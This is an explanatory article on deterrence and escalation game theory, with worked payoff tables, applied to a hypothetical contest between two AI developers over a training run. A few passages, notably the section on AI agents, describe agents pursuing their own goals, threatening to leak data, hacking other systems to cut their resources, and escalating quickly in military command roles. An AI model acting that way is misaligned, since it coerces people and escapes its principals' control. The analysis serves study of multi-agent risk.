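# Escalation and deterrence among AI agents and developers with private information

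## Threats, escalation and private information

Deterrence is the attempt to stop another party from acting by threatening a response it would rather avoid. If the other party acts anyway, whoever made the threat has to decide whether to carry it out and how far to go. The parties escalate when they intensify the conflict that follows, in one step or several. Most of the theory dates from the Cold War, when strategists wanted to know how two nuclear powers could confront each other without a general war. More recently, researchers have asked whether it also applies to the companies that develop advanced AI, the governments behind them, and AI agents, which are systems that pursue goals and take actions with little supervision.

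In a hypothetical case, developer A is deciding whether to start a very large training run, the computation that produces a new AI model. Its rival, B, considers the run dangerous, perhaps because the model may be unsafe or because it would leave B hopelessly behind. If A goes ahead, B can accept the run, interfere in a limited way (for instance, by knocking part of A's computing cluster offline for two weeks), or try to destroy the project by erasing the model and its backups and wrecking the machines. A can retaliate against either kind of attack. Neither developer knows how far the other would go.

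A is the Challenger here and decides whether to upset the status quo. B is the Defender, which wants to keep the status quo and decides how to respond to a challenge. Deterrence works if A considers what B might do and decides not to start the run.

### Two levels of conflict

Kilgour and Zagare (2007) analysed a game with the same structure in *Explaining Limited Conflicts*. B makes a Limited response if it answers the run with the milder kind of interference. If A then just repairs the cluster, the result is Limited conflict, in which both sides have fought below a threshold and stopped. If A instead sets out to destroy B's own project, B must either yield or respond in kind, and responding in kind leads to All-out conflict. B can also make an Unlimited response straight away, and A must then choose between yielding and All-out conflict.

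A threshold that both sides recognise separates the two levels. Kilgour and Zagare took the idea from Thomas Schelling, one of the founders of deterrence theory, and set two conditions for it. Both sides must have complete and accurate information about whether anyone has crossed the threshold, and crossing it must substantially escalate the conflict. The first use of a nuclear weapon would meet both conditions.

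*Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 monograph that the research institute RAND produced for the US Air Force, defines escalation more loosely, as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold which at least one participant considers significant. This definition allows for escalation that nobody chose. Suppose B corrupts some of A's training data and considers this a nuisance, while A, which cannot replace the data, sees it as an attack on the whole project. The monograph classes such a case as inadvertent escalation, because B acted on purpose but did not think the act was escalatory. If B's malicious code spread to systems B never meant to touch, the escalation would be accidental.

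Players in Kilgour and Zagare's game escalate only on purpose, which limits how well it applies to AI. It is hard to draw a line between slowing a training run and ruining it that both A and B would recognise. If B works covertly, A also faces the problem of attribution, or working out who carried out an attack, and may not even be sure that there was one.

### Capable and credible threats

A threat is capable if carrying it out would leave the other side worse off than under the status quo. If A would lose far less from two weeks' delay than it would gain from the run, B's threat to interfere is not capable, and A will start the run even if it is certain that B will interfere. A threat is credible if the other side believes its maker would prefer to carry it out when the time came. If B fears retaliation for interfering more than it fears the run, and A knows this, B's threat is not credible,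 however much damage interference would do.

Kilgour and Zagare illustrate the difference with the German invasion of Belgium in 1914. Belgium's threat to resist was neither credible nor capable, because Germany did not think Belgium preferred to fight and wanted to invade whether or not it fought. Britain's threat to defend Belgian neutrality may have been capable, but the German chancellor did not believe Britain would go to war.

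A simplified version of the running example shows more clearly what each property does. B can resist only by launching an attack meant to destroy the project. If B attacks, A either backs down or strikes back, and striking back means a fight. Each side knows the other's preferences. Backward induction solves such a game by working out what the player making the last decision would choose, then moving back one decision at a time.

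If developers A and B both rank a fight last, A would back down if B attacked. B foresees this and prefers an A that has backed down to an A with a finished model, so B would attack if A started the run. A foresees this and never starts. B's threat to fight is not credible, but A is still deterred because its own threat to fight back is not credible either.

In *Perfect Deterrence Theory*, Zagare analyzes the preferences in the first three rows below. The fourth row applies the same method to one more combination of preferences.

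| Preferences | If B attacked, A would | If A started the run, B would | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A prefers a fight to the status quo. B prefers a fight to accepting the run. | strike back | attack | A starts the run and they fight |
| A and B both rank a fight last. | back down | attack | A does not start |
| A prefers a fight to backing down, but the status quo to a fight. B ranks a fight last. | strike back | accept the run | A starts the run and B accepts it |
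| A prefers a fight to backing down, but the status quo to a fight. B prefers a fight to accepting the run. | strike back | attack | A does not start |

When A would rather fight than forgo the run, B's threat fails even if A fully believes it. Zagare concludes that capability is necessary for deterrence. It is not sufficient, because an A that would rather forgo the run than fight will still start it if it knows that B will give way. Credibility is neither necessary nor sufficient. In this small game, a threat that is both capable and credible always works, but Zagare does not consider the combination sufficient in the full theory, which also covers mutual deterrence and players who are unsure of each other's preferences.

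Backward induction yields a subgame perfect equilibrium, which rules out empty threats. A Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by departing alone, can include them. Suppose B would rather accept A's run than fight, because A would strike back, but B vows to attack anyway. If A believes the vow and holds off, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, because B never has to carry out the threat. In a subgame perfect equilibrium, a concept due to the economist Reinhard Selten, every player's strategy must be the best choice at every decision point, including points that play never reaches. (A subgame is the rest of the game from such a point onwards.) B would accept the run once it had started, so its vow to attack cannot be part of a subgame perfect equilibrium.

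Much Cold War theory assumed that war was the worst outcome for everyone. Zagare objects that carrying out a threat of war would then never be rational, so deterrence could work only if governments were rational when being deterred and irrational when deterring others. He instead lets players differ in whether they prefer fighting to yielding.

### Private information and types

In the table, each developer knows the other's preferences. More realistically, B's leaders have some idea whether they would go through with an attack, and A's leaders can only guess. Private information is what one player knows and the others do not. A player's type is its privately known preferences, and the other players assign probabilities to the types it could be.

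A Hard player prefers carrying out its threat at a given level to yielding there, and a Soft player prefers yielding. B can carry out a threat at two levels in Kilgour and Zagare's game, so there are four types of B:

- A Hard/Hard B would interfere if A started the run, and would strike back if A then tried to destroy its project.
- A Hard/Soft B would interfere, but would yield if A raised the conflict to the upper level.
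- A Soft/Hard B would rather accept the run than enter a limited exchange, yet would answer an attempt at destruction in kind. Kilgour and Zagare compare this type to a state that relies on "massive retaliation", the threat of a huge response in place of a proportionate one.
- A Soft/Soft B would yield at both levels.

A has a threat only at the upper level, so its type is either Hard or Soft. The two developers' types can combine in eight ways.

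Asking B about its type would not help A much, because a Soft B gains by passing for a Hard one, so both types would give the same answer. Credibility is therefore the probability that A assigns to B being Hard. Costly signals, disclosure and binding commitments can shift that probability, where available.

Games with private information call for a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, a set of strategies and beliefs in which each player acts optimally given its beliefs at every decision point, and updates those beliefs by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies. Suppose A initially believes there is a 40 per cent chance that B is Hard at the upper level, and that in equilibrium such a B always answers the run with limited interference, while a B that is Soft at the upper level does so one time in three. A starts the run and part of its cluster goes down. The probability that B is Hard and interferes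 was 0.4, and the probability that B is Soft and interferes was 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.2. A should now believe there is a 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.2), or about 67 per cent, chance that B will strike back if A goes further. Even if A would have taken the risk at 40 per cent, it may well stop at 67 per cent. These strategies form an equilibrium only if B's choices are also optimal against an A that reasons this way.

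Bayes' rule does not determine what A should believe after seeing a move that no type makes in equilibrium. The definition leaves this belief open, and different beliefs can support different equilibria. This is one reason games with private information often have several equilibria.

### AI agents, companies and states

The threats available to B depend on what kind of actor it is. A company has many limited responses, such as suing A over patents or data, hiring away the engineers who would manage the run, or lobbying for rules that forbid it. These all take time, and A may be able to tolerate the delay, in which case the threat is not capable. Executives who ordered the project's destruction would risk prison, so A has good reason to think that a company is Soft at the upper level unless a government backs it.

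A state has more options, such as covertly sabotaging the cluster or bombing the building. Some strategists want to organise such threats into a regime called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). States also have long practice in staying below the threshold for major conflict. A separate RAND report covers the "measures short of war" that Russia, China and Iran have used to test how much the United States will tolerate before entering such a conflict.

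An AI agent may act for a principal, the person or organisation that deployed it, or pursue goals of its own. Its responses are mostly digital. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) mentions threats to reveal private information that an AI surveillance tool has extracted, and hacking another system to limit its resources or its capacity to operate. It also warns of rapid unintended escalation if militaries give AI systems a role in command and control. An agent with the authority to choose a response is an exception to the claim, described as almost axiomatic in the earlier *Dangerous Thresholds*, that people escalate and weapons do not. A may have dealt with B's directors for years and still not know what their agent would do, because the agent's type need not match theirs. If the agent pursues its own goals, it may also be unclear what would hurt it,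 and so whether any threat against it is capable.

### How the question entered AI research

*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, January 2020) sets out a research agenda on conflict between actors with very powerful AI, including states, AI laboratories and the AI systems themselves. Clifton expected AI to change strategic interaction. AI systems might be better able to make credible commitments and to model one another, and they might alter themselves or build successors.

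Clifton drew on the theory of crisis bargaining, which asks why rational states fight even though both lose something by fighting. In one of his examples, adapted from the political scientist Robert Powell, two countries dispute a territory. The same reasoning applies to two developers, A and B, competing for a market worth 100 to the winner (the figures here are invented). A would win an open fight 60 per cent of the time, and fighting costs each side 15. A can then expect 60 − 15 = 45 from a fight, and B can expect 40 − 15 = 25. If they instead drew lots at the same odds, they could expect 60 and 40. Both do better by drawing lots, so a fight needs some further explanation. Clifton considers two explanations the most plausible. The loser of the draw may not honour the result, or the two sides may hold different private information about the odds and have reasons to misrepresent it.

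Higher costs of fighting can make peace easier to reach. The agenda's sections on credibility and bargaining describe a result by Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay about two players who know each other's costs but not each other's strength, and who agree on how strength affects the chance of winning. A peaceful settlement exists if and only if the costs are large enough, because it has to satisfy the strongest type that each player might be. Suppose the players are dividing 100, and the strongest A would win 80 per cent of its fights against an average B, while the strongest B would win 70 per cent against an average A. If fighting costs each player 15, they need at least 65 and 55, which add up to 120, so no settlement can satisfy both. If it costs each of them 30, they need 50 and 40, which add up to 90, and a settlement becomes possible. The agenda adds that real players will probably not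 know each other's costs.

The agenda cites earlier work in deterrence theory by Kilgour and Zagare on the question of credibility. It also gives a reason to doubt that subgame perfection will predict what AI systems do. In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to split a sum and a second accepts or refuses. If the second refuses, neither gets anything. People typically refuse unfair offers, even though any offer above zero beats nothing. AI systems controlled by humans, and those that picked up humanlike habits in training, may likewise carry out threats even when doing so leaves them worse off.

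In 2025, Hammond and colleagues, including Clifton, listed conflict as a failure mode of groups of AI agents, along with miscoordination and collusion. They defined conflict as any outcome between parties with partly opposed interests that could be improved for someone without making anyone else worse off. This includes a wasteful lawsuit as well as an attack on a data centre. They traced part of the problem to private information. A player unsure of its opponent has to weigh the gain from demanding more against the risk of refusal, and it will sometimes demand too much. They warned that more capable AI may not remove this problem, because it comes from incentives rather than a lack of ability.

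## Deterrence when the only response is unlimited

Suppose again that B can only accept A's run or try to destroy the project, but that the players no longer know each other's preferences.

### When only the Defender's type is private

In the simplest version, A does not know whether B is Hard and would attack, or Soft and would accept the run. A gets 100 if it completes the run unopposed, 60 if it never starts, and 20 if B attacks (the figures are only illustrative). Let p be the probability that A assigns to B being Hard. Starting the run is worth 20p + 100(1 − p), or 100 − 80p, and staying out is worth 60. A therefore stays out if p is above one half. More generally, A stays out if

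p > (success − status quo) / (success − fight)

which here is (100 − 60) / (100 − 20). The numerator is what A gains if the challenge works, and the denominator is the gap between the best and worst results of trying.

If the status quo were worth 80 to A, a 25 per cent chance of a Hard B would be enough to deter it. If the status quo were worth 60 and a fight left A with 50, the chance would have to be 80 per cent. If a fight left A with more than 60, no probability would be high enough, because the threat would no longer be capable.

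B might try to lower the threshold by making a fight worse for A. If a fight left A with −100, the threshold would fall to 20 per cent. But a fight that ruins A may well ruin B too, which would make B less likely to be Hard. In Zagare's theory, a threat is therefore not capable unless the harm from conflict reaches a minimum, and beyond a maximum, further harm does nothing for deterrence. He favours threats that are harmful enough to deter but not so harmful that nobody believes them, and he opposes the "overkill" arsenals that most classical deterrence theorists supported.

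### When both types are private

B may be just as unsure about A. In *Asymmetric Deterrence*, Zagare and Kilgour (1993) analysed a game in which the Challenger can start a crisis and the Defender can then capitulate or resist. If the Defender resists, the Challenger can back down or fight. Each player knows whether it would rather fight than back down, but not whether the other would. The following payoffs fit that description.

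| Outcome | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| A never starts the run | 60 | 100 |
| A starts and B accepts | 100 | 20 |
| A starts, B attacks, A backs down | 0 | 80 |
| A starts, B attacks, A strikes back | 20 if Hard, −20 if Soft | 40 if Hard, 0 if Soft |

A Hard B always attacks, because even a fight is better for it than accepting the run. A Soft B attacks only if it thinks A is likely enough to back down. If the chance that A is Hard is r, attacking is worth 80(1 − r) to a Soft B and accepting is worth 20, so it attacks if r is below 75 per cent. A Hard A starts the run if it estimates the chance of an attack at below 50 per cent, and a Soft A does so if its estimate is below 40 per cent.

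With these payoffs, and leaving aside borderline cases, the game has four kinds of perfect Bayesian equilibrium.

| Equilibrium | When it exists | What A does | What B does if A starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Always | Neither type starts | A Hard B attacks. A Soft B does too, if the Hard type alone would not deter A |
| Separation | B is 40 to 50 per cent likely to be Hard | Only a Hard A starts | Only a Hard B attacks |
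| Bluffing | B is less than 40 per cent likely to be Hard, and A less than 75 per cent | A Hard A starts, and a Soft A sometimes does | A Hard B attacks, and a Soft B sometimes does |
| Open challenge | B is less than 40 per cent likely to be Hard, and A more than 75 per cent | Both types start | Only a Hard B attacks |

Deterrence is the only equilibrium when B is more than 50 per cent likely to be Hard. Below that, it coexists with one of the others. If A is also more than 75 per cent likely to be Hard, deterrence requires an odd belief. If A started the run, B would have to raise its estimate that A is Soft to at least 25 per cent, even though a Hard A has more to gain by starting. Zagare reports the same pattern across the four main models of his theory when information is incomplete: a deterrence equilibrium always exists, but it is hardly ever the only one.

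The bluffing equilibrium explains why players who dread a fight may still risk one. Suppose A is 50 per cent likely to be Hard and B 20 per cent. A Hard A always starts the run, and a Soft A starts it one time in three. When B sees the run begin, it raises its estimate that A is Hard from 50 to 75 per cent, which leaves a Soft B indifferent between attacking and accepting. A Soft B attacks one time in four and a Hard B always attacks, so the total chance of an attack is 0.2 + 0.8 × 1/4 = 40 per cent. At that chance, a Soft A is indifferent between starting the run and holding back.

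A Soft A bluffs because B will probably let the run go ahead, and a Soft B attacks because A may be bluffing. All-out conflict follows whenever B attacks a Hard A, which happens 20 per cent of the time. In half of those cases B is Soft and would have preferred to accept the run.

Zagare and Kilgour applied similar reasoning to the Eisenhower administration's policy of massive retaliation in *Modeling 'massive retaliation'* (1993). The Defender in this model relies entirely on the threat of escalation, so it must either capitulate or escalate when challenged. War can be a rational outcome of this two-stage game only when the players have private information about their preferences, and it is then inevitable under some conditions. A Challenger averse to all-out war may still start a crisis, and a Defender averse to it may still escalate one.

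They also found that Challengers who prefer war to capitulation always start a conflict, whatever the players believe. This is not a general rule about Hard Challengers, because in the numerical game above even a Hard A stays out if B is likely enough to attack.

*Modeling Massive Retaliation* (Zagare and Kilgour, 2009) contrasts an all-or-nothing school of strategy with one that accepts limited war. Drawing on Gacek's history of American defence policy, it traces the all-or-nothing school to the Swiss military writer Henri Jomini, who held that success comes from applying superior force decisively where an opponent is most vulnerable.

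### The threat that leaves something to chance

Private information does not help a Defender much if everyone knows that carrying out the threat would be suicidal. If an attack on A's project would certainly bring down B as well, A can be nearly sure that B is Soft. Schelling's solution was for B to threaten a risk of disaster instead of disaster itself. B does something that might get out of control and keeps doing it until A gives way. Schelling called this "the threat that leaves something to chance", also the title of a chapter in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980).

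History News Network's *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance* retells Thomas Schelling's best-known illustration. Two climbers roped together are quarrelling at the edge of a crevasse. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, since both would die. But one can move closer to the edge, where a slip is more likely, and the other may give in before anyone slips.

Developer B could do something similar by putting its defences under automated systems that might mistake an ordinary outage for an attack and retaliate against everything A owns. B would not want this to happen, but a longer dispute would bring more outages, and A might abandon its run to end the danger.

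Suppose a player gets 100 if the other gives way and 0 if it gives way itself. A disaster gives A −400 and B −900. If a player that holds on is sure to win unless there is a disaster, A would accept up to a 20 per cent risk of disaster, the point at which its expected gain (0.8 × 100) equals its expected loss (0.2 × 400). B would accept only up to 10 per cent. The highest risk a player would accept is one measure of its resolve. A's is higher, so it seems that B will give way first.

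### Powell's brinkmanship model

In *Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD* (1987), the political scientist Robert Powell noted that several analyses of mutually assured destruction had reached that conclusion, and he disputed it. *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information* extended his argument a year later. It models a crisis in which two states take turns bargaining, each uncertain of the other's resolve. Powell found that the more resolved state may lose.

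Using the figures above, suppose holding on for one more turn carries a 5 per cent risk of disaster, and a player will give way at its next turn if the other has not done so by then. Holding on is worthwhile for A if it thinks the chance of B giving way is above 21 per cent. B has more to lose, so it must think the chance of A giving way is above 47 per cent. If A's estimate is 15 per cent and B's is 60 per cent, A gives way and B wins despite being less resolved. In Powell's model these estimates cannot be arbitrary, because they have to be consistent with the strategies the players actually follow.

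Powell also found that greater resolve may make a state less likely to prevail and may lower its expected payoff. The bluffing equilibrium of the earlier game can reproduce the first effect. Suppose an unopposed run becomes worth 160 to A instead of 100, and B knows this. If B still attacked 40 per cent of the time, a Soft A would always start. The chance of an attack therefore has to rise to 62.5 per cent before a Soft A is again indifferent between starting and not starting. A's greater resolve thus lowers the chance that it starts the run and completes it unopposed from 40 to 25 per cent.

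A more valuable status quo also does not necessarily make a challenge less likely. In the same equilibrium, raising A's value for the status quo from 60 to 70 does not change how often A starts the run, because a Soft A bluffs just often enough to keep a Soft B indifferent, and B's payoffs have not changed. The only difference is that B attacks less often. In the simple threshold formula, by contrast, a better status quo always makes A easier to deter.

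Powell also found that reducing misperception may destabilise a crisis. Suppose B is Soft, but A thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that it is Hard, so A stays out. If better intelligence lowers A's estimate to 20 per cent, A is closer to the truth, but the bluffing equilibrium now exists. In that equilibrium, the chance of all-out conflict with this Soft B rises from zero to 12.5 per cent. Another of Powell's results is that crises involving severe conflicts of interest are less likely than crises over milder ones.

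### When limited capabilities also shape the outcome

In a pure contest of this kind, a state can only choose how much risk to run. Kenkel and Schram (2024), in *Mechanism Design Goes to Nuclear War*, object that states in real crises also use ordinary capabilities that affect the outcome directly. They argue that Western countries arm Ukraine because the weapons help it fight, not because those countries expect Russia to back down first. Sending the weapons still carries a risk of a wider war.

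Kenkel and Schram first examined "contests of nerves", in which only risk matters. They used mechanism design, which gives results for a whole class of games without specifying the order of moves. They found that more resolved types always take greater risks and do better on average. They point out in a footnote that the same pattern appears in every model with probabilistic escalation in Powell's 1990 book, though it sounds like the opposite of his findings. The likeliest explanation is that the comparisons differ. Kenkel and Schram compare types that an opponent cannot tell apart and so treats alike. In the example above, by contrast, B knows that A's prize has risen from 100 to 160 and adjusts.

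The pattern can reverse in what they call "contests of capabilities", where limited actions have direct costs that vary with resolve. In their example, a Defender responds to a challenge with a mild or a strong measure. The mild measure secures 40 per cent of the disputed asset with a 5 per cent risk of war, while the strong measure secures 75 per cent with a 20 per cent risk. The Defender's expected payoffs are as follows.

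| Contest and type of Defender | Mild measure | Strong measure |
|---|---|---|
| Nerves, less resolved | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Nerves, more resolved | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Capabilities, less resolved | −0.085 | 0.04 |
| Capabilities, more resolved | 0.275 | 0.18 |

In the contest of nerves, the more resolved Defender chooses the strong measure because war would be less bad for it. In the contest of capabilities, it chooses the mild measure, even though war would still be less bad for it than for the less resolved type. This is because the strong measure lowers its payoff by 0.30 more than the mild one does, compared with 0.05 more for the less resolved type. In that contest, an outsider who took the strong measure as evidence of resolve would mistake the less resolved type for the more resolved one.

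Whether resolve leads to more risk-taking depends partly on how this extra cost varies between types and on how quickly the risk of war rises as a state does more. Resolve matters more when the risk rises steeply. If the risk hardly rises, states choose mainly by direct cost.

Preparations for a limited fight can also change the risk of a larger one. *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* (Schram, 2025) presents a model with no private information in which a Defender first chooses how strong its conventional forces will be. A Challenger then decides whether to try to take an asset, and the Defender decides whether to fight for it. Neither would deliberately start a nuclear war over the asset, but a conventional war might become nuclear by accident. Evenly matched forces fight for longer, which leaves more time for such an accident.

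Let p now be the Defender's chance of winning a conventional war, which grows with its forces. Deterrence requires p to meet two conditions:

- The Defender must be willing to fight, so p ≥ 1 − αv<sub>D</sub> / (c<sub>D</sub> + nN<sub>D</sub>).
- The Challenger must prefer not to fight, so p ≥ αv<sub>C</sub> / (c<sub>C</sub> + nN<sub>C</sub>).

The subscripts stand for Defender and Challenger. The value of the asset is v, the cost of conventional war per unit of time is c, and the loss in a nuclear exchange is N. Nuclear accidents happen during a war at rate n, and α scales how quickly the war ends by conventional means.

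Increasing n makes war worse for both sides, so it tightens the condition on the Defender and relaxes the one on the Challenger. *Appendix For “Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance”* (2025) illustrates this with α at 0.2, costs of war of 6 for the Defender and 1.5 for the Challenger, and nuclear losses of 40 and 30, respectively. Suppose the Defender values the asset at 20.

If the Challenger values the asset at only 2, deterrence depends on the Defender's own willingness to fight. The Defender needs a 33 per cent chance of winning if there is no nuclear risk. If that risk, n, rises to 0.03, it needs 44 per cent and must arm more heavily. If the Challenger values the asset at 6, the difficulty is making war unattractive to the Challenger. The Defender then needs an 80 per cent chance of winning without nuclear risk, but only 50 per cent with it. An added risk of catastrophe can therefore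 raise or lower the conventional strength the Defender needs, depending on how much the Challenger values the asset.

Schram also finds that the fear of accidents can make states more aggressive once they decide to act, because a quick victory leaves less time for escalation. He offers this as an explanation of the Soviet repression of the Hungarian Revolution in 1956 and of India's actions in Kashmir in 2019. Powell's earlier model, from 2015, generally predicts restraint. It lets the Defender raise the nuclear risk directly, publicly and credibly. Schram objects in his appendix that a state could merely claim to have adopted a riskier launch system, which is harder to observe than troops.

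The argument for speed depends on the assumption that long wars are the dangerous ones. Schram leaves to future research whether a larger first strike or faster decisions would themselves raise the risk. The question matters a good deal for automated responders, and Schram includes automated launch decisions among the things that increase n.

### Whether leaders run such risks

Zagare and Kilgour object that Schelling's mechanism requires leaders willing to risk catastrophe, and that leaders rarely behave as risk-takers. Zagare cites evidence against the coercive bargaining tactics that Schelling and his followers recommended. Vesna Danilovic found that when a state tries to protect a third party, which is called extended deterrence, its regional interests predict the outcome much better than such tactics do. Paul Huth found that deterrence succeeded more often when states negotiated firmly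 but flexibly and matched the other side's deployments. A contributor to RJISSF's *Policy Roundtable II-5* is also sceptical, and suggests that Schelling's idea survived after 1990 because it was already in syllabuses and policies, not because people believed in it.

Brinkmanship does not require anyone to like risk. In the numerical example, both developers compare expected payoffs, and B holds on because it thinks A will probably give way. In an article on the psychology of brinkmanship, McDermott argues that chance gives leverage because leaders differ in their tolerance for risk, emotional self-control and resilience. A less cautious leader can still put pressure on a cautious one.

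This answers the claim that the mechanism needs risk-lovers, but it does not show that deliberately raising the risk usually works. The war in Ukraine is a mixed case. According to *Escalation Management in Ukraine* (2023), Vladimir Putin manipulated uncertainty to deter NATO from supporting Ukraine after Russia invaded. Joe Biden was determined to avoid a war between NATO and Russian forces, and his administration tried to reduce the uncertainty. His caution fits Zagare and Kilgour's view of leaders, but it also gave Putin's threats some effect, because fear of escalation limited American support for Ukraine without ending it.

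## Adding a limited response when preferences are known

In the games so far, B could only accept the run or try to destroy the project. Zagare and Kilgour (2000), in *Modeling extended deterrence*, point out that a model with all-or-nothing conflict cannot explain why some fights stay limited and others escalate. They therefore added a second level of conflict, producing the Asymmetric Escalation Game, which is the full version of the confrontation between A and B outlined at the beginning. The game is easiest to follow if the two developers know each other's preferences, so this section starts with that case.

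### The moves and outcomes

The game has up to four moves:

1. A starts the run or leaves the status quo alone.
2. If A starts, B accepts the run, makes a Limited response or makes an Unlimited response.
3. After a Limited response, A either stops there or escalates by trying to destroy B's project. After an Unlimited response, A either yields or strikes back at the same level.
4. If A escalated after a Limited response, B either yields or strikes back.

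These moves can lead to six outcomes. The payoffs come from a numerical example by Kilgour and Zagare.

| Outcome | What happens | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo (SQ) | A never starts the run | 60 | 100 |
| Defender concedes (DC) | A starts and B accepts | 100 | 50 |
| Limited conflict (DD) | B makes a Limited response and A stops there | 40 | 60 if Hard at the lower level, 40 if Soft |
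| Challenger wins by escalating (ED) | B makes a Limited response, A escalates, B yields | 45 | 20 |
| Defender wins by escalating (DE) | B makes an Unlimited response and A yields | 20 | 90 |
| All-out conflict (EE) | Both cross the threshold | 25 if Hard, 0 if Soft | 30 if Hard at the upper level, 0 if Soft |

In every label except SQ, the first letter is A's last choice and the second is B's. C means conceding, E means escalating, and D means pressing a demand or defying one without escalating. Neither player can give in after the game reaches DD or EE. Kilgour and Zagare instead treat the payoffs for these outcomes as covering the ways such a conflict might end.

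There are two routes to All-out conflict. Zagare (2009), in *Explaining the 1914 War in Europe*, uses the July crisis to illustrate the longer one. Austria-Hungary, backed by Germany, declared war on Serbia, and Russia made a Limited response by mobilising against Austria alone. Austria pressed on, and Russia then mobilised against Germany too. Russia would have taken the shorter route by ordering full mobilisation at the outset. Limited conflict need not involve shooting between the players. In 1914, it would have meant Austria agreeing to mediation after Russia's partial mobilisation.

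In Zagare and Kilgour's *Assessing Competing Defense Postures* (1995), a Limited response is supposed to match the challenge in scope and intensity. This is harder to picture for a training run than for a border clash, because a training run is not an attack on anyone. If B disables part of A's cluster in response, A may think that B has already gone further than A did.

### Why there are two types of A and four of B

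Most preferences in this game are fixed. Both players would rather win than lose, and in either case they prefer the lowest possible level of conflict. Only three comparisons vary, and each determines whether a player would carry out a threat.

A has one such comparison. If B makes an Unlimited response, A gets 20 by yielding, or by striking back gets 25 if it is Hard and 0 if it is Soft. B has two such comparisons, and each can go either way, so B has four types. At the lower level, B compares Limited conflict (60 or 40) with accepting the run (50). At the upper level, it compares All-out conflict (30 or 0) with yielding after A has escalated (20).

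In the previous section's game, a Hard B preferred an all-out fight to accepting the run. In this game, every type of B prefers accepting the run, worth 50, to All-out conflict, worth at most 30, so being Hard at the upper level matters only if A escalates first.

Zagare and Kilgour (2000), in *Asymmetric Escalation Game*, give the general order of the payoffs, which the numerical example follows:

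- For A: DC > SQ > ED > DD > EE if Hard > DE > EE if Soft.
- For B: SQ > DE > DD if Hard > DC > DD if Soft > EE if Hard > ED > EE if Soft.

When preferences are known, only this order matters. Any other numbers in the same order would produce the same choices.

### Solving the game

Suppose A is Hard and B is Hard at both levels. If A escalated after a Limited response, B would strike back, because that gives it 30 instead of 20. A would therefore stop at Limited conflict, which gives it 40 instead of 25. If B made an Unlimited response, A would strike back, because that gives it 25 instead of 20. B would therefore get 50 from accepting the run, 60 from a Limited response and 30 from an Unlimited one, so it would choose the Limited response. A stays out, because that gives it 60, while starting the run would give it 40.

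The table repeats the calculation for three other pairings. B's type at the lower level comes first.

| Step | Hard A, Hard/Hard B | Hard A, Hard/Soft B | Hard A, Soft/Hard B | Soft A, Soft/Soft B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If A escalated after a Limited response, B would | strike back | yield | strike back | yield |
| After a Limited response, A would | stop | escalate | stop | escalate |
| After an Unlimited response, A would | strike back | strike back | strike back | yield |
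| B's payoff from accepting | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| B's payoff from a Limited response | 60 | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| B's payoff from an Unlimited response | 30 | 0 | 30 | 90 |
| A's payoff from starting | 40 | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| Outcome | Status quo | Defender concedes | Defender concedes | Status quo |

The Hard/Soft B would fight at the lower level if the fight stayed there. But A knows this B would yield at the upper level, so A would escalate and win. B foresees this and accepts the run.

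The Soft/Hard B has the opposite problem. A would not dare to escalate against it, but this B does not want a limited exchange, and an Unlimited response would start a fight that it likes even less. Its readiness to fight at the upper level therefore achieves nothing against a Hard A that knows its preferences.

In the last pairing, neither player would carry out a threat at any level if it expected the other to fight. B would still make an Unlimited response, because it knows that A would yield. A therefore does not challenge the status quo.

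The same reasoning covers the other four pairings. A Soft A always yields to an Unlimited response. B then gets 90, its highest possible payoff once the run has started, so no type of B would accept a Soft A's run. Kilgour and Zagare's general result is that the status quo holds if A is Soft or if B is Hard at both levels. In the other three pairings, including a Hard A against a Soft/Soft B, A starts the run and B accepts it.

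None of the eight cases leads to fighting, because the only outcome A prefers to the status quo is B conceding. If A can predict B's response, it starts the run only when B will concede. A full explanation of a case like 1914 therefore needs private information, which allows A to start a run and be surprised by B's response.

The order of moves is slightly inconsistent, because A can yield if B crosses the threshold first but not if A crosses it first and B strikes back. Zagare considers this harmless when A is probably Hard. With known preferences, it is also harmless when A is Soft. Giving A the extra move would not change any of the eight outcomes, because a Hard A would keep fighting and B would still meet a Soft A's run with an Unlimited response.

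### What the second level changes

Removing one kind of response at a time shows what each contributes. Under "limited only" in the table below, B can accept the run or interfere in a limited way, and the game then ends. Under "unlimited only", B can accept the run or try to destroy the project, after which A yields or strikes back. The payoffs are the same as before.

| A's type | B's type | Limited only | Unlimited only | Both |
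|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Hard/Hard | Status quo holds | B concedes | Status quo holds |
| Hard | Hard/Soft | Status quo holds | B concedes | B concedes |
| Hard | Soft/Hard or Soft/Soft | B concedes | B concedes | B concedes |
| Soft | Hard/Hard or Hard/Soft | Status quo holds | Status quo holds | Status quo holds |
| Soft | Soft/Hard or Soft/Soft | B concedes | Status quo holds | Status quo holds |

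The "limited only" game has the same structure as the simplest deterrence game Quackenbush and Zagare could imagine in *Game Theory*. One state chooses whether to challenge, and the other responds to a challenge by conceding or fighting. A Soft Defender concedes, so the status quo does not survive. With a second level, two Soft players keep the status quo, and Kilgour and Zagare conclude that an extra level may make deterrence more stable. The stated case for NATO's policy of flexible response, which called for a credible low-level answer to aggression, rested on the same premise.

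The "unlimited only" column suggests a narrower reading, because two Soft players keep the status quo there too, although conflict has only one level. Zagare's three-move game gives the same result, as in the first section's example of two developers who both ranked a fight last. When B is Soft, it is protected because it can make a move that forces A to choose between yielding and a fight it wants to avoid. The second level provides such a move, but a game with one level can too.

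B must also be able to make that move immediately. If it always had to begin with limited interference, a Soft A would escalate against a Soft/Soft B, which would yield and end up with 20. B would do better to accept the run, so deterrence would fail.

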